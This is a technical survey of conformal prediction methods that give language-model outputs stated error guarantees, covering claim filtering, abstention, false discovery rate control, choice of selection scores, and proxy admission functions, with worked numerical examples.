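An abstention option that always passes is the new element most relevant to the sampling limit. In the experiments, it had a weight of 0.1, and 20 sampled responses shared the remaining 0.9. If all 20 reach the threshold, the system abstains with probability 10%. If only one does, the probability is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9/20), or 69%, and if none does, the system always abstains. The system therefore abstains more often on harder prompts without needing a separately trained predictor, but it also abstains 10% of the time on even the easiest prompts.

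With a finite number of calibration prompts, the guarantee holds exactly for a system that draws from a fixed pool of responses. For a system that samples directly from the underlying distribution, Emmenegger and colleagues prove the guarantee only in the limit as the number of responses per calibration prompt grows.

The experiments tested the method with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model than LLaMA-13B, on 682 biography prompts and 500 MATH problems. On the biographies, the error rate stayed within every target tested. The baseline removes doubtful claims from a finished response, so the experiments do not show how posterior sampling compares with methods that return sets.

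## How are single answers, or the claims within them, filtered to a stated error rate?

The methods below start from an answer the model has already written, whereas posterior sampling draws its single answer from a pool of samples. Some of these methods delete the doubtful parts, and others either release or withhold the whole answer.

### Deleting doubtful claims

Abraham Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is less detailed but still true, and an answer that makes no claim cannot be false. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, use this idea by linking each answer to the set of all statements that imply it. The answer is correct exactly when that set contains the truth, and removing detail makes the set larger. The user sees only the answer, and nobody has to list the set.

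Their method, conformal factuality, works as follows.

1. A language model writes an answer and splits it into claims, which are short statements that a reader could check one at a time.
2. A selection score rates each claim, with a high score meaning that the claim is probably true. One such score counts how often the claim recurs in five other answers to the same prompt.
3. For the calibration answers, annotators decide whether each claim c is admissible, so that A(c) is 1 or 0. For each answer i, the procedure records r_i, the lowest threshold that removes every inadmissible claim.
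4. The calibrated threshold is the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of these values.
5. For a new answer, the system keeps only the claims that score above the threshold, and a language model merges them into a text.

Since the system keeps only claims above the threshold, r_i is the highest score of any inadmissible claim in the answer. If an answer has no inadmissible claims, r_i is the lowest possible score, which is 0 in the invented example below.

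| Calibration answer | Claims and their scores | r_i |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | true 0.9, true 0.7, false 0.4, true 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 2 | true 0.8, false 0.6, true 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | true 0.9, true 0.6, true 0.2 | 0 |

With n = 3 and α = 0.25, the formula gives rank 3, so the threshold is the largest of the three values, 0.6. Suppose a new answer about the council and its bridge contains four claims.

| Claim | Score | True? |
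|---|---|---|
| The council voted to close the bridge. | 0.9 | yes |
| The vote took place on Tuesday. | 0.7 | yes |
| The closure ends in July. | 0.5 | no |
| The bridge needs repairs. | 0.3 | yes |

The user receives "The council voted on Tuesday to close the bridge." The filter has removed the false July claim and a true claim about repairs. With α = 0.5, the threshold would be 0.4 and the July claim would remain. With α = 0.2, the formula gives rank 4, but there are only three calibration answers, so the system deletes every claim.

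The guarantee is

P( A(c) = 1 for every retained claim c ) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee follows from the rank argument for classifiers. The filtered answer contains an inadmissible claim exactly when the new answer's r is higher than the calibrated threshold. If the answers are exchangeable, this happens with probability at most α. The guarantee is marginal and holds for any selection score.

The 1−α target applies to whole answers, not individual claims. If an answer has ten claims and each is independently true with probability 97%, all ten are true only 74% of the time. A 90% target is therefore much stricter than requiring 90% of claims to be true. It also counts one false claim as the same failure as ten, which Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, consider too rigid. Mohri and Hashimoto offer a looser version that requires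 only a chosen fraction of the retained claims to be true, but found that it gained little.

The proof requires only that an empty answer be judged correct. Every calibration answer then has at least one safe threshold, so calibration can't end in the null result that Quach and colleagues' method returns when no setting passes.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found many errors in earlier labels from crowd workers. On biographies, fewer than a third of the original answers were free of false claims. Filtering raised that share to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, filtering raised the share by about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the claims. On MATH, it raised the share by a similar amount and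 removed a tenth of the claims. Average factuality over 1,000 random splits closely matched the targets, but each split had only 25 calibration answers, and the rate varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

Asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people of that name, and the filtered biography described only Sleepy John Estes, the blues guitarist. Every remaining claim was true, but a user who meant the American football player would no longer learn that the name was ambiguous.

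### Claims that depend on one another

Conformal factuality assumes that the merged text is correct exactly when each claim in it is correct on its own. This saves a lot of labelling, because one label per claim is enough to determine whether any version of the answer is correct. The assumption suits biographies, where a birth date is right or wrong regardless of the sentences around it. It is less suited to mathematical arguments, where a step may make sense only after the steps before it.

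*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem about points on a straight line, two of which have unknown coordinates p and q. The model calculates the slope as −3/2 from one pair of points and as −9/(p−2) from another, then sets the two equal. Later it makes an arithmetic mistake in solving for q, which makes its final answer wrong. Claim-by-claim filtering removes the mistake and the final answer, but it also removes the step that introduced −9/(p−2). The next step still sets "these" equal, so a reader can no longer tell where one side of the equation came from. The filtered answer still counts as a success because each remaining claim is true.

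Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore change the admission function. They call an ordered list of claims coherently factual if each claim follows from the question, accepted background knowledge and the claims before it. What counts as background knowledge depends on the task. The irrationality of √2 normally does, but not when the task is to prove it.

A language model first draws a graph of which steps rely on which. The system then keeps a step only if its score passes the threshold and every step it relies on is also kept. Suppose steps 1, 2 and 3 score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, and step 3 relies on the other two. At a threshold of 0.6, claim-by-claim filtering keeps steps 1 and 3, while the graph method keeps only step 1. At 0.4, both methods keep all three.

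Varying the threshold produces a short series of versions of each answer, from empty to complete. For each calibration answer, the procedure finds the lowest threshold at which the resulting version and all stricter ones are coherently factual. It then takes the conformal quantile of these thresholds as before. If people judge the versions directly, the guarantee holds even when the graph is wrong, though a poor graph may cause more text to be removed. A less laborious procedure uses human judgments of single steps and relies on the graph for the rest, so mistakes in the graph can lead to wrong labels.

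Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried calibrating claim by claim and then deleting any step that had lost its support. This often overshot the requested rate because the threshold doesn't account for deletions made after calibration. With the calibrated graph method, about 80% of claims remained at 90% coherent factuality on MATH problems, and nearly 90% remained at 85%. The method doesn't extend to biographies, for which the generated graphs were nonsensical and contained cycles, because the facts of a person's life aren't derived from one another.

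The coherent fragments also helped GPT more when it attempted the problems again. It made errors on 28% of the problems when it answered from scratch, 26% when it completed fragments filtered claim by claim, and 10% when it completed fragments that the graph method had filtered at α = 0.05.

A coherent argument may stop before it reaches the answer. At α = 0.1, only 64% of the error-free outputs contained the correct final answer, the same share as under claim-by-claim filtering. A sound argument about something else would also meet the definition, although Rubin-Toles and colleagues report that the models they studied consistently tried to answer the question. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, 2026) applies a similar rule to physics problems and reports 91.7% scientific validity but only 50.1% accuracy.

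### Empty answers count as successes

Like an abstention in Generative Prediction Sets, an answer that loses all its claims counts as a success. The success rate therefore has two parts:

P(success) = P(empty) + P(not empty) × P(all claims admissible | not empty).

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested filtering on systems that look up documents before answering and use what they find in one search to choose the next. They used two models on three question-answering datasets. At the 95% target, 96–97% of responses had only supported claims, compared with 56–76% without filtering. But between 49% and 90% of responses were empty, depending on the model and dataset.

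A follow-up, *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026), reports similar results for a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, in a system where the model controls when to search again. On Natural Questions, the 95% target left only 17% of responses non-empty, and 89% of those were fully supported. The overall success rate, which counts empty responses as successes, was about 98%, but only 15% of questions received a non-empty, fully supported answer, compared with 65% without the filter. The filter emptied fewer responses on TriviaQA, where 51% kept at least one claim and 96% of those were fully supported.

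The small calibration sets contribute to this loss of claims. Each one had 30 questions, so the 95% target gives rank ⌈31 × 0.95⌉ = 30, and the threshold is the highest score that any unsupported claim received. A single unsupported claim with a high score can therefore raise the threshold enough to leave most new answers empty. The figures are rough, since each dataset supplied only 60 questions and the model family that wrote the answers also labelled the claims.

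Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, propose reporting the share of non-empty outputs, and factuality among those outputs alone. They also measure whether the output still has enough correct information to answer the question. A low score could result from either the original answer or the filter, so they also calculate this measure only for answers that were sufficient before filtering. The filter only deletes text, so it can lower this last figure but cannot raise the quality of what the model wrote. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (discussed in a later section) instead relax the promised level for some prompts so that the filter keeps more text.

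### Three error rates for whole answers

Deleting every claim in an answer amounts to abstaining. A system can also leave the text unchanged and decide only whether to release it. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, prefer this because deleting claims can make a response vague. Their system gives the whole answer a selection score and releases it if the score is high enough.

Suppose a system handles 100 prompts as follows. For the withheld answers, "correct" and "wrong" describe what the user would have seen.

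| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Withheld | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

A developer might make a promise about any of three figures:

- the rate of wrong answers over all prompts, which is 8/100, or 8%;
- the error rate among released answers, which is 8/40, or 20%;
- the share of correct answers that the system releases, which is 32/50, or 64%.

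The error rate among released answers equals the error rate over all prompts divided by the share of prompts that get an answer. If the system answers 40% of prompts, a limit of 8% over all prompts therefore allows an error rate of 0.08/0.4 = 20% among the answers users see. If it answered only 10 of 100 prompts, the same limit would allow 8 of those 10 answers to be wrong.

### Conformal abstention limits wrong answers over all prompts

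Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, give each prompt a loss of 1 if the system answers and the answer is wrong. The loss is 0 if the answer is right or the system abstains. Raising the threshold λ can only turn answers into abstentions, so conformal risk control applies directly. For this loss, it picks the smallest λ for which

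(number of calibration prompts answered wrongly + 1)/(n+1) ≤ α.

If the 100 prompts in the table were the calibration set, a target of α = 0.1 would allow at most nine wrong answers, so this threshold would pass. A target of 0.08 would allow only seven.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues compute the selection score by sampling several answers and counting how many agree with one another, using the language model itself to identify matches. They return the answer with the most matches, or abstain if it has too few. The method kept the error rate within its target when they tested it with a Gemini Pro model.

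Agreement between samples can't reveal a mistake that the model makes in every sample. Suppose all the samples give the same wrong answer for 12% of prompts. These answers get the highest possible score, so any threshold that withholds them also withholds every other answer. With α = 0.1, the system would have to abstain on every prompt, provided the calibration set was large enough to reflect the 12%.

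Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, recommend limiting the error rate over all prompts when the total number of errors has a fixed cap. At α = 0.08, a system that receives 1,000 prompts releases at most 80 wrong answers on average, whether it answers 100 prompts or 900. A hospital that can tolerate only a certain number of mistakes per month might want this limit.

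A person reading a released answer, however, already knows that the system chose to answer, so the relevant figure is the error rate among released answers. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, criticise the original form of conformal abstention on this ground. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) draws the same distinction between the two rates.

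### Limiting the error rate among released answers

A higher threshold can increase this rate, which makes it harder to control and means that ordinary conformal risk control does not apply. For example, if a higher threshold withholds ten of the 32 correct answers in the table and none of the wrong ones, the error rate among released answers rises from 8/40 to 8/30.

*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) explains that selection also breaks exchangeability. Suppose a developer sets the threshold just above the highest-scoring wrong answer in the calibration set. All the calibration answers above it are then correct, but only because the developer used the calibration set to choose the threshold. New answers above it may still be wrong. The exchangeability argument holds if the selection rule treats calibration and test cases symmetrically, but a threshold chosen from the calibration set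 alone does not.

Conformal alignment handles the problem by selecting from a batch of m new answers. Gui and colleagues use "alignment" to mean any property that the user requires of an output, so an aligned output is what this report calls admissible. They first train a predictor on separate labelled examples and use its output as the selection score. For each new answer j, they then calculate a conformal p-value:

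p_j = (1 + number of inadmissible calibration answers that score at least as high as j)/(n+1).

A small p-value means that few inadmissible calibration answers scored as well as the new answer. The chance that a new answer is inadmissible and has a p-value of t or less is at most t.

The system then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to limit false positives across many tests. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/m, and releases the k answers with the smallest p-values. For example, take n = 99, m = 5 and α = 0.2.

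| Rank k | Bad calibration answers scoring as high | p-value | Limit αk/m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 30 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 60 | 0.61 | 0.20 |

The system releases the top three answers. The limit grows with k because the expected number of bad answers that pass is divided by the total number that pass. With a cut-off at p = 0.10, at most 5 × 0.10 = 0.5 of the five new answers would be bad and still pass, on average. Three answers pass, and 0.5/3 is about 17%, which is within the 20% target. With a cut-off at p = 0.31, four answers pass, and the same calculation gives 1.55/4, or about 39%, which exceeds the target.

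The result is a limit on the false discovery rate, which is the expected value of

(number of inadmissible answers released)/(number of answers released),

where the fraction counts as 0 if the system releases nothing. This convention matters when batches are small. Suppose a system releases nothing for 90% of batches and a single wrong answer for the other 10%. Its false discovery rate is 10%, even though every answer it ever releases is wrong. With a batch of one prompt, the false discovery rate is simply the probability of releasing a wrong answer, which is what conformal abstention controls. Bai and Jin note that in very large batches it comes close to the error rate among released answers. A chatbot that handles prompts one at a time therefore gains little from this promise, while a hospital that screens hundreds of generated reports together may gain a lot.

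Gui and colleagues tested the method on batches of 500 questions and on radiology reports. For the questions, they counted an answer as admissible if its ROUGE-L overlap with the reference was at least 0.3, so the guarantee concerns overlap rather than correctness.

Bai and Jin extend both kinds of guarantee to graded losses, such as the distance in meaning between a generated report and an expert's. For each new case, they construct a number e ≥ 0, called an e-value, such that the expected value of L × e is at most 1, where L is the unknown loss. If the system releases an answer only when e is at least 1/α, its loss is at most α × L × e, so its expected loss over all prompts is at most α.

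A developer who wants one threshold for a continuing stream of prompts can use a two-level guarantee instead. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) estimates the error rate at each threshold, calculates an upper confidence bound, and releases as many answers as the bound permits. If 8 of 40 released calibration answers are wrong, the observed error rate is 20%, but an exact binomial upper bound at 95% confidence is about 33%. Certifying a 20% rate from 40 released answers would require no more than three errors. These figures assume a threshold fixed beforehand. A search over many thresholds must also account for thresholds that pass by chance, as Learn Then Test does. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) emphasises that this step is still needed when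 the selection score ranks errors well.

### Keeping the correct answers

None of these guarantees limits how many correct answers the system withholds. Gui and colleagues measure power, the share of admissible answers that their method releases. They try to maximize it within the error limit but do not guarantee any particular level.

A developer can set the threshold so that a new correct answer passes with a stated probability. In the 100-prompt example, the model gave 50 correct answers. If the threshold is the fifth-lowest of their scores, a new correct answer scores at least that high with probability 46/51, or about 90%, by the usual rank argument. Kuwahara and colleagues apply the same idea to summaries. They score each sentence of a document by importance and calibrate the threshold so that, with probability at least 1−α, the summary keeps a chosen share of the important sentences.

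Xu and colleagues try to get from this share to the error rate among released answers. Their version of conformal abstention first fixes the proportion of prompts to answer, then estimates a lower bound on the share of correct answers released. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(correct | released) = P(released | correct) × P(correct)/P(released).

With the table's numbers, this is 0.64 × 0.5/0.4, or 80%. The formula is right, but the proof uses the model's accuracy on the calibration set as if it were the true accuracy. With 100 calibration prompts and an accuracy near 50%, the observed accuracy has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the result is closer to an estimate than to the finite-sample guarantee that Xu and colleagues claim.

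### Trivial ways to meet each target

If the error rate is the share of all prompts that get a wrong answer, a system that never answers satisfies any limit. A system that answers only eight prompts in a hundred, and gets all eight wrong, satisfies a limit of 8%.

Never answering also gives a false discovery rate of zero. The error rate among released answers is then undefined, but a system can keep it low by answering only a few very easy questions. *I-CALM* (2026) warns that a model can lower this rate by refusing more often. To check whether refusals fall on the right questions, its evaluation makes the model give a best guess after each abstention. In the table, the system withheld 42 of the 50 wrong answers, but also 18 of the 50 correct ones.

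The share of correct answers that are released has the opposite loophole, because a system that releases everything scores 100% even if half of its answers are wrong. Likewise, a "summary" that repeats the whole document keeps every important sentence.

Bland answers can satisfy all three targets at once. If the admission function checks only for false statements, a model could answer every question about the council with "The council held a vote." Every answer would be admissible, and the model would withhold none of them. The admission function must also require that the answer address the question, because a stricter error rate would not exclude these answers.

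*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) addresses the loopholes that come from answering too rarely. It certifies the error rate among released answers together with the share of prompts answered and a measure of usefulness, which adds a value for each answer and subtracts a penalty for each abstention. If an answer adds 1 and an abstention subtracts 0.5, the system in the table scores (40 − 30)/100, or 0.1 per prompt. A system that answers only ten of the 100 prompts and gets two wrong has the same 20% error rate but scores (10 − 45)/100, or −0.35.

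## What does a poor selection score cost?

The guarantees in the last two sections hold for any selection score, even a random one. If a score separates good outputs from bad ones poorly, users still get the promised coverage, but depending on the method, they also get longer lists of answers, wait for more samples, lose true claims or receive no answer.

### Equal coverage, unequal outputs

Suppose every answer contains seven true claims and three false ones. A developer filters the answers with conformal factuality, using α = 0.2 and a large calibration set, so the threshold has to remove all three false claims from 80% of answers. If the claims' scores are independent, each false claim must fall below the threshold with probability 0.8^(1/3), or about 93%. This probability is the same whichever score the developer uses, but the number of true claims removed along with the false ones depends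 on the score.

The table compares three scores. The random score gives each claim a random number between 0 and 1. The informative score gives each true claim the highest of three such numbers and each false claim the lowest of three. The perfect score ranks every true claim above every false claim and orders the false claims at random.

| Selection score | False claims deleted | True claims deleted | Empty answers | Non-empty answers with no false claim |
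|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 93% | 93% | 48% | 32% |
| Informative | 93% | 20% | about 0% | 80% |
| Perfect | 93% | 0% | 0% | 80% |

All three scores meet the 80% target, but the random one does so mostly by removing every claim from an answer. The informative score ranks a true claim above a false one 95% of the time, yet filtering with it still removes a fifth of the true claims. The threshold has to be higher than the score of every false claim in most answers, so a few high-scoring false claims can raise it enough to remove many true ones.

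For sets of answers, a poor score means extra draws. In the earlier example, a draw was admissible with probability 0.5 for easy prompts and 0.1 for hard ones, and a 90% guarantee took 16 draws per prompt. If the score separated easy prompts from hard ones, the same guarantee would take 5 draws for easy prompts and 17 for hard ones, an average of 11. If the score identified admissible outputs perfectly, sampling could stop at the first one and would take about 5 draws on average, with a limit of 16.

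When a system can abstain, the effect of a poor score also depends on which error rate the developer limits. Suppose a model answers 80% of prompts correctly. If at most 10% of all prompts may get a wrong answer, a system with a random score can answer half the prompts, so it withholds half of the correct answers. If at most 10% of released answers may be wrong, a random score can't meet the limit, because 20% of released answers are wrong however few the system releases.

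### Stopping rules for sets

Quach and colleagues compared four ways to decide when to stop sampling. The baseline stops based on the number of draws and keeps every output. The second method uses the same stopping rule but discards near-duplicates. The other two also discard outputs, but one stops when the highest likelihood in the set is large enough, and the other when the sum of the likelihoods is. All four stayed within the target on average, so they differed only in efficiency.

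The likelihood rules produced much smaller sets than the baseline on TriviaQA, where answers are a few words long. But the baseline's sets were about as small as the others on news summaries and X-ray reports, possibly because likelihood is a weaker guide to the quality of long texts. In one news example, the likelihood scores indicated high confidence in the second summary, although the summaries in the set missed some of the main ideas in the reference.

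The scores ranked differently on wasted draws, which Quach and colleagues measured as the share of draws made after the first admissible output. The best-likelihood rule generally wasted a smaller share than both the sum and the baseline. Counting draws while discarding duplicates gave sets about as short as those from the likelihood rules, but sampling still went on too long. Discarding duplicates therefore reduces what the user has to read, but the operator needs a good stopping score to reduce model calls.

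Another comparison used a second procedure, which highlights sentences within the set that are likely to be correct on their own. The guarantee limits how often any highlighted sentence is wrong, and a better score lets the procedure highlight more correct ones. Scoring sentences with a classifier built for the task recovered more of the human reference than scoring them with the language model's own likelihood. The likelihood of a sentence depends on the text before it, so a correct sentence that follows a mistake can score too low.

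### Five scores for claims

Mohri and Hashimoto tested five ways to score the claims in GPT-4's answers.

- *Random* scoring draws a number for each claim without looking at it.
- *Positional* scoring ranks earlier claims above later ones.
- *Model confidence* asks GPT-4 to rate each claim between 0 and 1.
- *Frequency* scoring samples five more answers and has GPT-4 check each claim against them. An answer that supports the claim adds 1, one that contradicts it subtracts 1, and an unrelated one adds nothing.
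- *Oracle* scoring uses the human labels, so it is impossible in practice but shows the best achievable result.

Random and positional scoring were the baselines. Both scores that use GPT-4 balanced factuality and the amount of text kept reasonably well, and Mohri and Hashimoto found frequency scoring especially promising. The results in the previous section used frequency scoring, and the filter removed between a tenth and a half of the claims, depending on the dataset. The oracle would delete only false claims, so its deletions show how much of that loss was unavoidable.

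At α = 0.2, the filter removed close to half of the claims from most biographies, so it did not reach its target only by emptying the hardest ones. Some biographies still lost all their claims. The filter reduced GPT-4's paragraph about Luis Guillermo Rivera, a Colombian high jumper, to a statement of uncertainty and a recommendation to use a search engine.

The confidence prompt may explain some lost claims. It instructs GPT-4 to give a 1 to obvious facts and a 0 to facts that hardly anyone could know, such as an obscure person's birthday, so a true but little-known birth date should score low. Frequency scoring measures whether the model repeats a claim across answers, which is a closer proxy for truth but requires five extra answers per prompt.

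Because a single threshold applies to all answers, a good score has to be comparable between prompts as well as within them. Positional scores are not comparable between prompts when the answers differ in length. Mohri and Hashimoto define the score of the j-th claim out of m as m − j, so the first claim scores 19 in an answer with 20 claims and 4 in an answer with 5. A threshold of 5 would remove every claim from the short answer while keeping most of the long one.

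Another experiment replaced each score with its rank within the answer, divided by the number of claims. The share of claims removed then varied less between answers but was higher on average, probably because ranks don't distinguish an answer full of doubtful claims from one with none.

### Checking claims against retrieved documents

Chen and colleagues ran a broader comparison for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system gives the language model reference documents along with the question. To separate filtering from retrieval, they assumed the system always finds a text sufficient to answer the question. For biographies this was the person's Wikipedia page, and for search queries it was the long answer in Natural Questions. For mathematics problems, GPT-5-nano wrote a summary of the necessary background. GPT-5-nano also split the answers into claims and labelled each as factual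 or not.

The comparison covered two families of selection score. In the first, a language model is given the claim, usually with the reference, and outputs a confidence rating. These models ranged from SmolLM2, with 135 million parameters, to gpt-oss, with 117 billion. The second family uses entailment models, which are small classifiers trained to predict whether one text supports another. One version compares the claim with the whole reference. The others compare it with each sentence separately and either average the results or reject the claim if any sentence contradicts it.

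**Measures of informativeness.** Chen and colleagues use "sufficient correctness" to mean the share of all answers with enough correct information to answer the question. Conditional sufficient correctness is the number of answers that are sufficient after filtering divided by the number that were sufficient before. If 70 of 100 answers were sufficient before filtering and 35 are afterwards, sufficient correctness is 35% and the conditional version is 50%.

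The conditional figure can never be lower than the unconditional one, because both have the same numerator and the conditional one's denominator is never larger. They report that it always matched or exceeded the unconditional figure and take this as evidence that filtering largely preserves useful content, but their formula guarantees that result. A wide gap between the figures, as on mathematics and Natural Questions, shows that many answers were insufficient before filtering. The level of the conditional figure is the evidence about the filter, and in the example it is 50% whether or not the gap is wide.

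At high factuality targets, the filter often left outputs with little or no content, as in Rehman and Yeh's experiments, and it kept only a limited share of true claims whichever score it used. Giving the scorer the reference text raised the share of true claims kept and, at high targets, the share of non-empty answers.

Asking a language model for a numerical score worked better than asking for a yes or no. A yes-or-no score has only two levels, so if more than a share α of answers contain a false claim marked "yes", the only safe threshold deletes every claim. Averaging several responses also helped consistently, but asking the model to reason step by step or to highlight evidence did not.

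Larger scorers did not consistently perform better. On biographies, performance improved with size among the Llama models, showed no pattern among the SmolLM2 models and got worse among the Qwen3 models. At α = 0.05, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters preserved sufficient information about as well as the version with 32 billion.

On biographies, a small entailment model given the whole reference matched or beat the language models' confidence scores. On mathematics, the language models' scores kept more true claims and left fewer answers empty, with similar factuality. A mathematical step often follows from the reference only after some calculation, which may be harder for a small classifier than matching a biographical fact to a Wikipedia page.

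Entailment takes much less computation than scoring with gpt-oss-20b, but the difference is smaller than the factor of over 100 that Chen and colleagues claim. For 2,000 tokens, they estimate 1.44 × 10¹³ operations for gpt-oss-20b and 4.9 × 10¹¹ for the entailment model, a ratio of about 29. Against Qwen3-8B the ratio is about 67. Averaging five responses from gpt-oss-20b would raise the ratio to nearly 150, so their figure may be fair for that setting. Even a factor of 29 matters, because the system has to score every claim in every answer.

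A workshop paper at ICML 2025, *On the Scoring Functions for RAG-based Conformal Factuality*, reached a different conclusion. Language models with access to the reference generally did better than entailment, keeping more true claims and holding up better when invented claims were added to the answers. Entailment let through the fewest of those invented claims. That can be a strength, but it can also result from a strict threshold, which deletes more true claims. Since the ranking changed with the task even within the study by Chen and colleagues, a developer should compare both kinds of score on the intended task.

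A score that takes less computation uses information the retrieval system already has. In *Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality*, Feng, Sui and colleagues (2025) compare texts by cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when a model represents two texts in nearly the same way. They multiply each retrieved document's similarity to the question by its similarity to the claim. The highest product is the claim's score. If one document gives 0.8 × 0.9 and another gives 0.5 × 0.95, the score is 0.72. At the same factuality level, their filter kept up to 60% more claims than methods that rely on the language model alone.

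A claim can score high on similarity to a document that doesn't support it. For example, "The bridge is closed until July" closely resembles a document that gives June as the end date. If such errors are common in the calibration set, the threshold rises to remove them. This preserves the guarantee but also removes true claims.

### Choosing or training a score

A threshold on a single score uses only the order of the values. A model that gives every true claim 0.99 and every false claim 0.98 is badly overconfident, but its scores still separate true claims from false ones perfectly. Fitting a strictly increasing curve that turns raw scores into accurate probabilities doesn't change which claims pass, because the calibrated threshold moves with the scores. Such a curve can help when a method adds scores together, as in the summed-likelihood stopping rule, because it changes how much each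 output contributes.

Scores such as likelihood, frequency and a model's stated confidence need no extra labels. Ready-made entailment models have already been trained on labels from other tasks. A developer can also train a predictor of admissibility on labelled outputs, as Shahrokhi and colleagues and Gui and colleagues do. Training should aim to rank inadmissible outputs below admissible ones across all prompts, especially the highest-scoring inadmissible outputs, since these set the threshold.

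Training the score uses labels that could otherwise go to calibration. More calibration data makes the threshold more stable but does not improve a score that ranks outputs badly. With a random score and an unlimited calibration set, the filter in the first table would still delete 93% of the true claims. A developer with a few thousand labels therefore often has good reason to use some of them to train the score.

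### Why the best score on the calibration data can fail

A developer who builds several scores may calibrate each one, then deploy the one that gives the most useful outputs, along with its threshold. This can break the guarantee, because the selected score is more likely to have a threshold that is too lenient by chance.

Suppose each answer contains one false claim among several true ones, with n = 99 and α = 0.1. The developer tries five random scores, which are all equally worthless. For each score, the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 values given to the false claims. A threshold of 0.86 deletes 86% of all claims and removes the false claim from 86% of new answers. Typical results follow.

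| Score | Success on calibration answers | Claims deleted | Success on new answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 99 | 90% | 90% |
| B | 90 of 99 | 93% | 93% |
| C | 90 of 99 | 86% | 86% |
| D | 90 of 99 | 92% | 92% |
| E | 90 of 99 | 89% | 89% |

The developer picks C because it deletes the fewest claims. C seems better only because its false claims happened to score low in this calibration set, and on new answers it falls four percentage points short of the target. The calibration results don't reveal this shortfall, because every score succeeds on 90 of the 99 calibration answers. On average, the best of five such scores succeeds on about 86% of new answers, and the best of ten on about 85%.

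The loss shrinks as the calibration set grows. With 1,000 examples, the best of five would still achieve about 89%. The loss is also small when one score is clearly better than the rest, because the developer would then pick that score whichever examples were drawn. The risk is greatest with many candidates of similar quality, which are easy to create without noticing. Chen and colleagues tested 16 prompting strategies with each of four language models on biographies, which makes 64 possible scores. Publishing such a comparison does no harm, but a team that used the same examples to pick the best score and calibrate it would lose the guarantee.

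The simplest remedy is to choose the score on one batch of labelled examples and calibrate it on another. If the developer uses 50 of the 99 answers to choose and 49 to calibrate, the threshold is the 45th smallest of 49 scores, and average coverage is 45/50, or 90%, whichever score was chosen. With fewer answers left for calibration, the threshold is less stable, and the standard deviation of its long-run coverage rises from about 3 percentage points to about 4.

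Quach and colleagues followed this approach. For each task, they set aside 2,000 prompts to train the scores that needed training and another 2,000 to compare scores, then ran the final trials on the remaining prompts. Their theory also requires that the function that measures a set's confidence not depend on the calibration data.

A developer with few labels may prefer to use all of them for every score and correct for multiple tests by making each threshold stricter. For a single score with n = 99 and α = δ = 0.1, the two-level guarantee requires a threshold at the 94th smallest value. With five scores, the Bonferroni correction allows each threshold a failure probability of 0.02, which raises the required rank to the 96th. With probability at least 90%, all five thresholds then reach 90% coverage, so the developer can deploy whichever score keeps the most claims. With random scores, the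 stricter rank raises the average share of claims deleted from 94% to 96%.

A developer could also use Learn Then Test to choose the score, by calibrating it together with the three thresholds that Quach and colleagues use, provided the list of candidate scores is fixed before calibration. Each extra score adds settings to test, but using a separate part of the data to order the settings, as Pareto Testing does, can limit the resulting loss of statistical power.

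**Including the new case in the choice.** Selecting a score does not weaken the coverage guarantee if the selection treats the new case exactly like the calibration cases. For a classifier, the system can treat each label in turn as the true one and choose the best score using all n+1 cases. It keeps the label if the new case, with that label, ranks low enough among them under the chosen score. When the tested label is the true one, the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, so the usual rank argument applies to whichever score is chosen.

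The same idea works for claims, but the computation grows quickly with the number of claims. An answer with ten claims has 1,024 possible combinations of true and false, and the system would have to choose a score and run the test for each one. It could then show only the claims that are true in every combination that passes. This method uses every label for both selection and calibration, but for long answers it is far more practical to use separate data for the two steps.

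## What does the guarantee mean when acceptability is judged by a weak proxy?

The guarantee is defined by the admission function A, but users care about the target quality G. If A is a poor proxy for G, the guarantee can be less useful to them even when the outputs are unchanged. This differs from the effect of a poor selection score, which makes the outputs less useful but leaves the guarantee intact. Unless a source is named, the bound and numerical examples below are this report's own calculations.

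### When everything admissible is good

In the favourable case, the rule may reject good outputs but never admits a bad one, so A(y) = 1 implies G(y) = 1. Any set with an admissible output then contains a good one, so the loss under G is no larger than the loss under A on every prompt. Quach and colleagues prove as a corollary that the guarantee carries over. If calibration keeps the miss rate under A at or below α with probability 1−δ, it does the same for the miss rate under G.

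The argument also works for filters. If every admissible claim is true, an answer whose remaining claims are all admissible contains no false claim.

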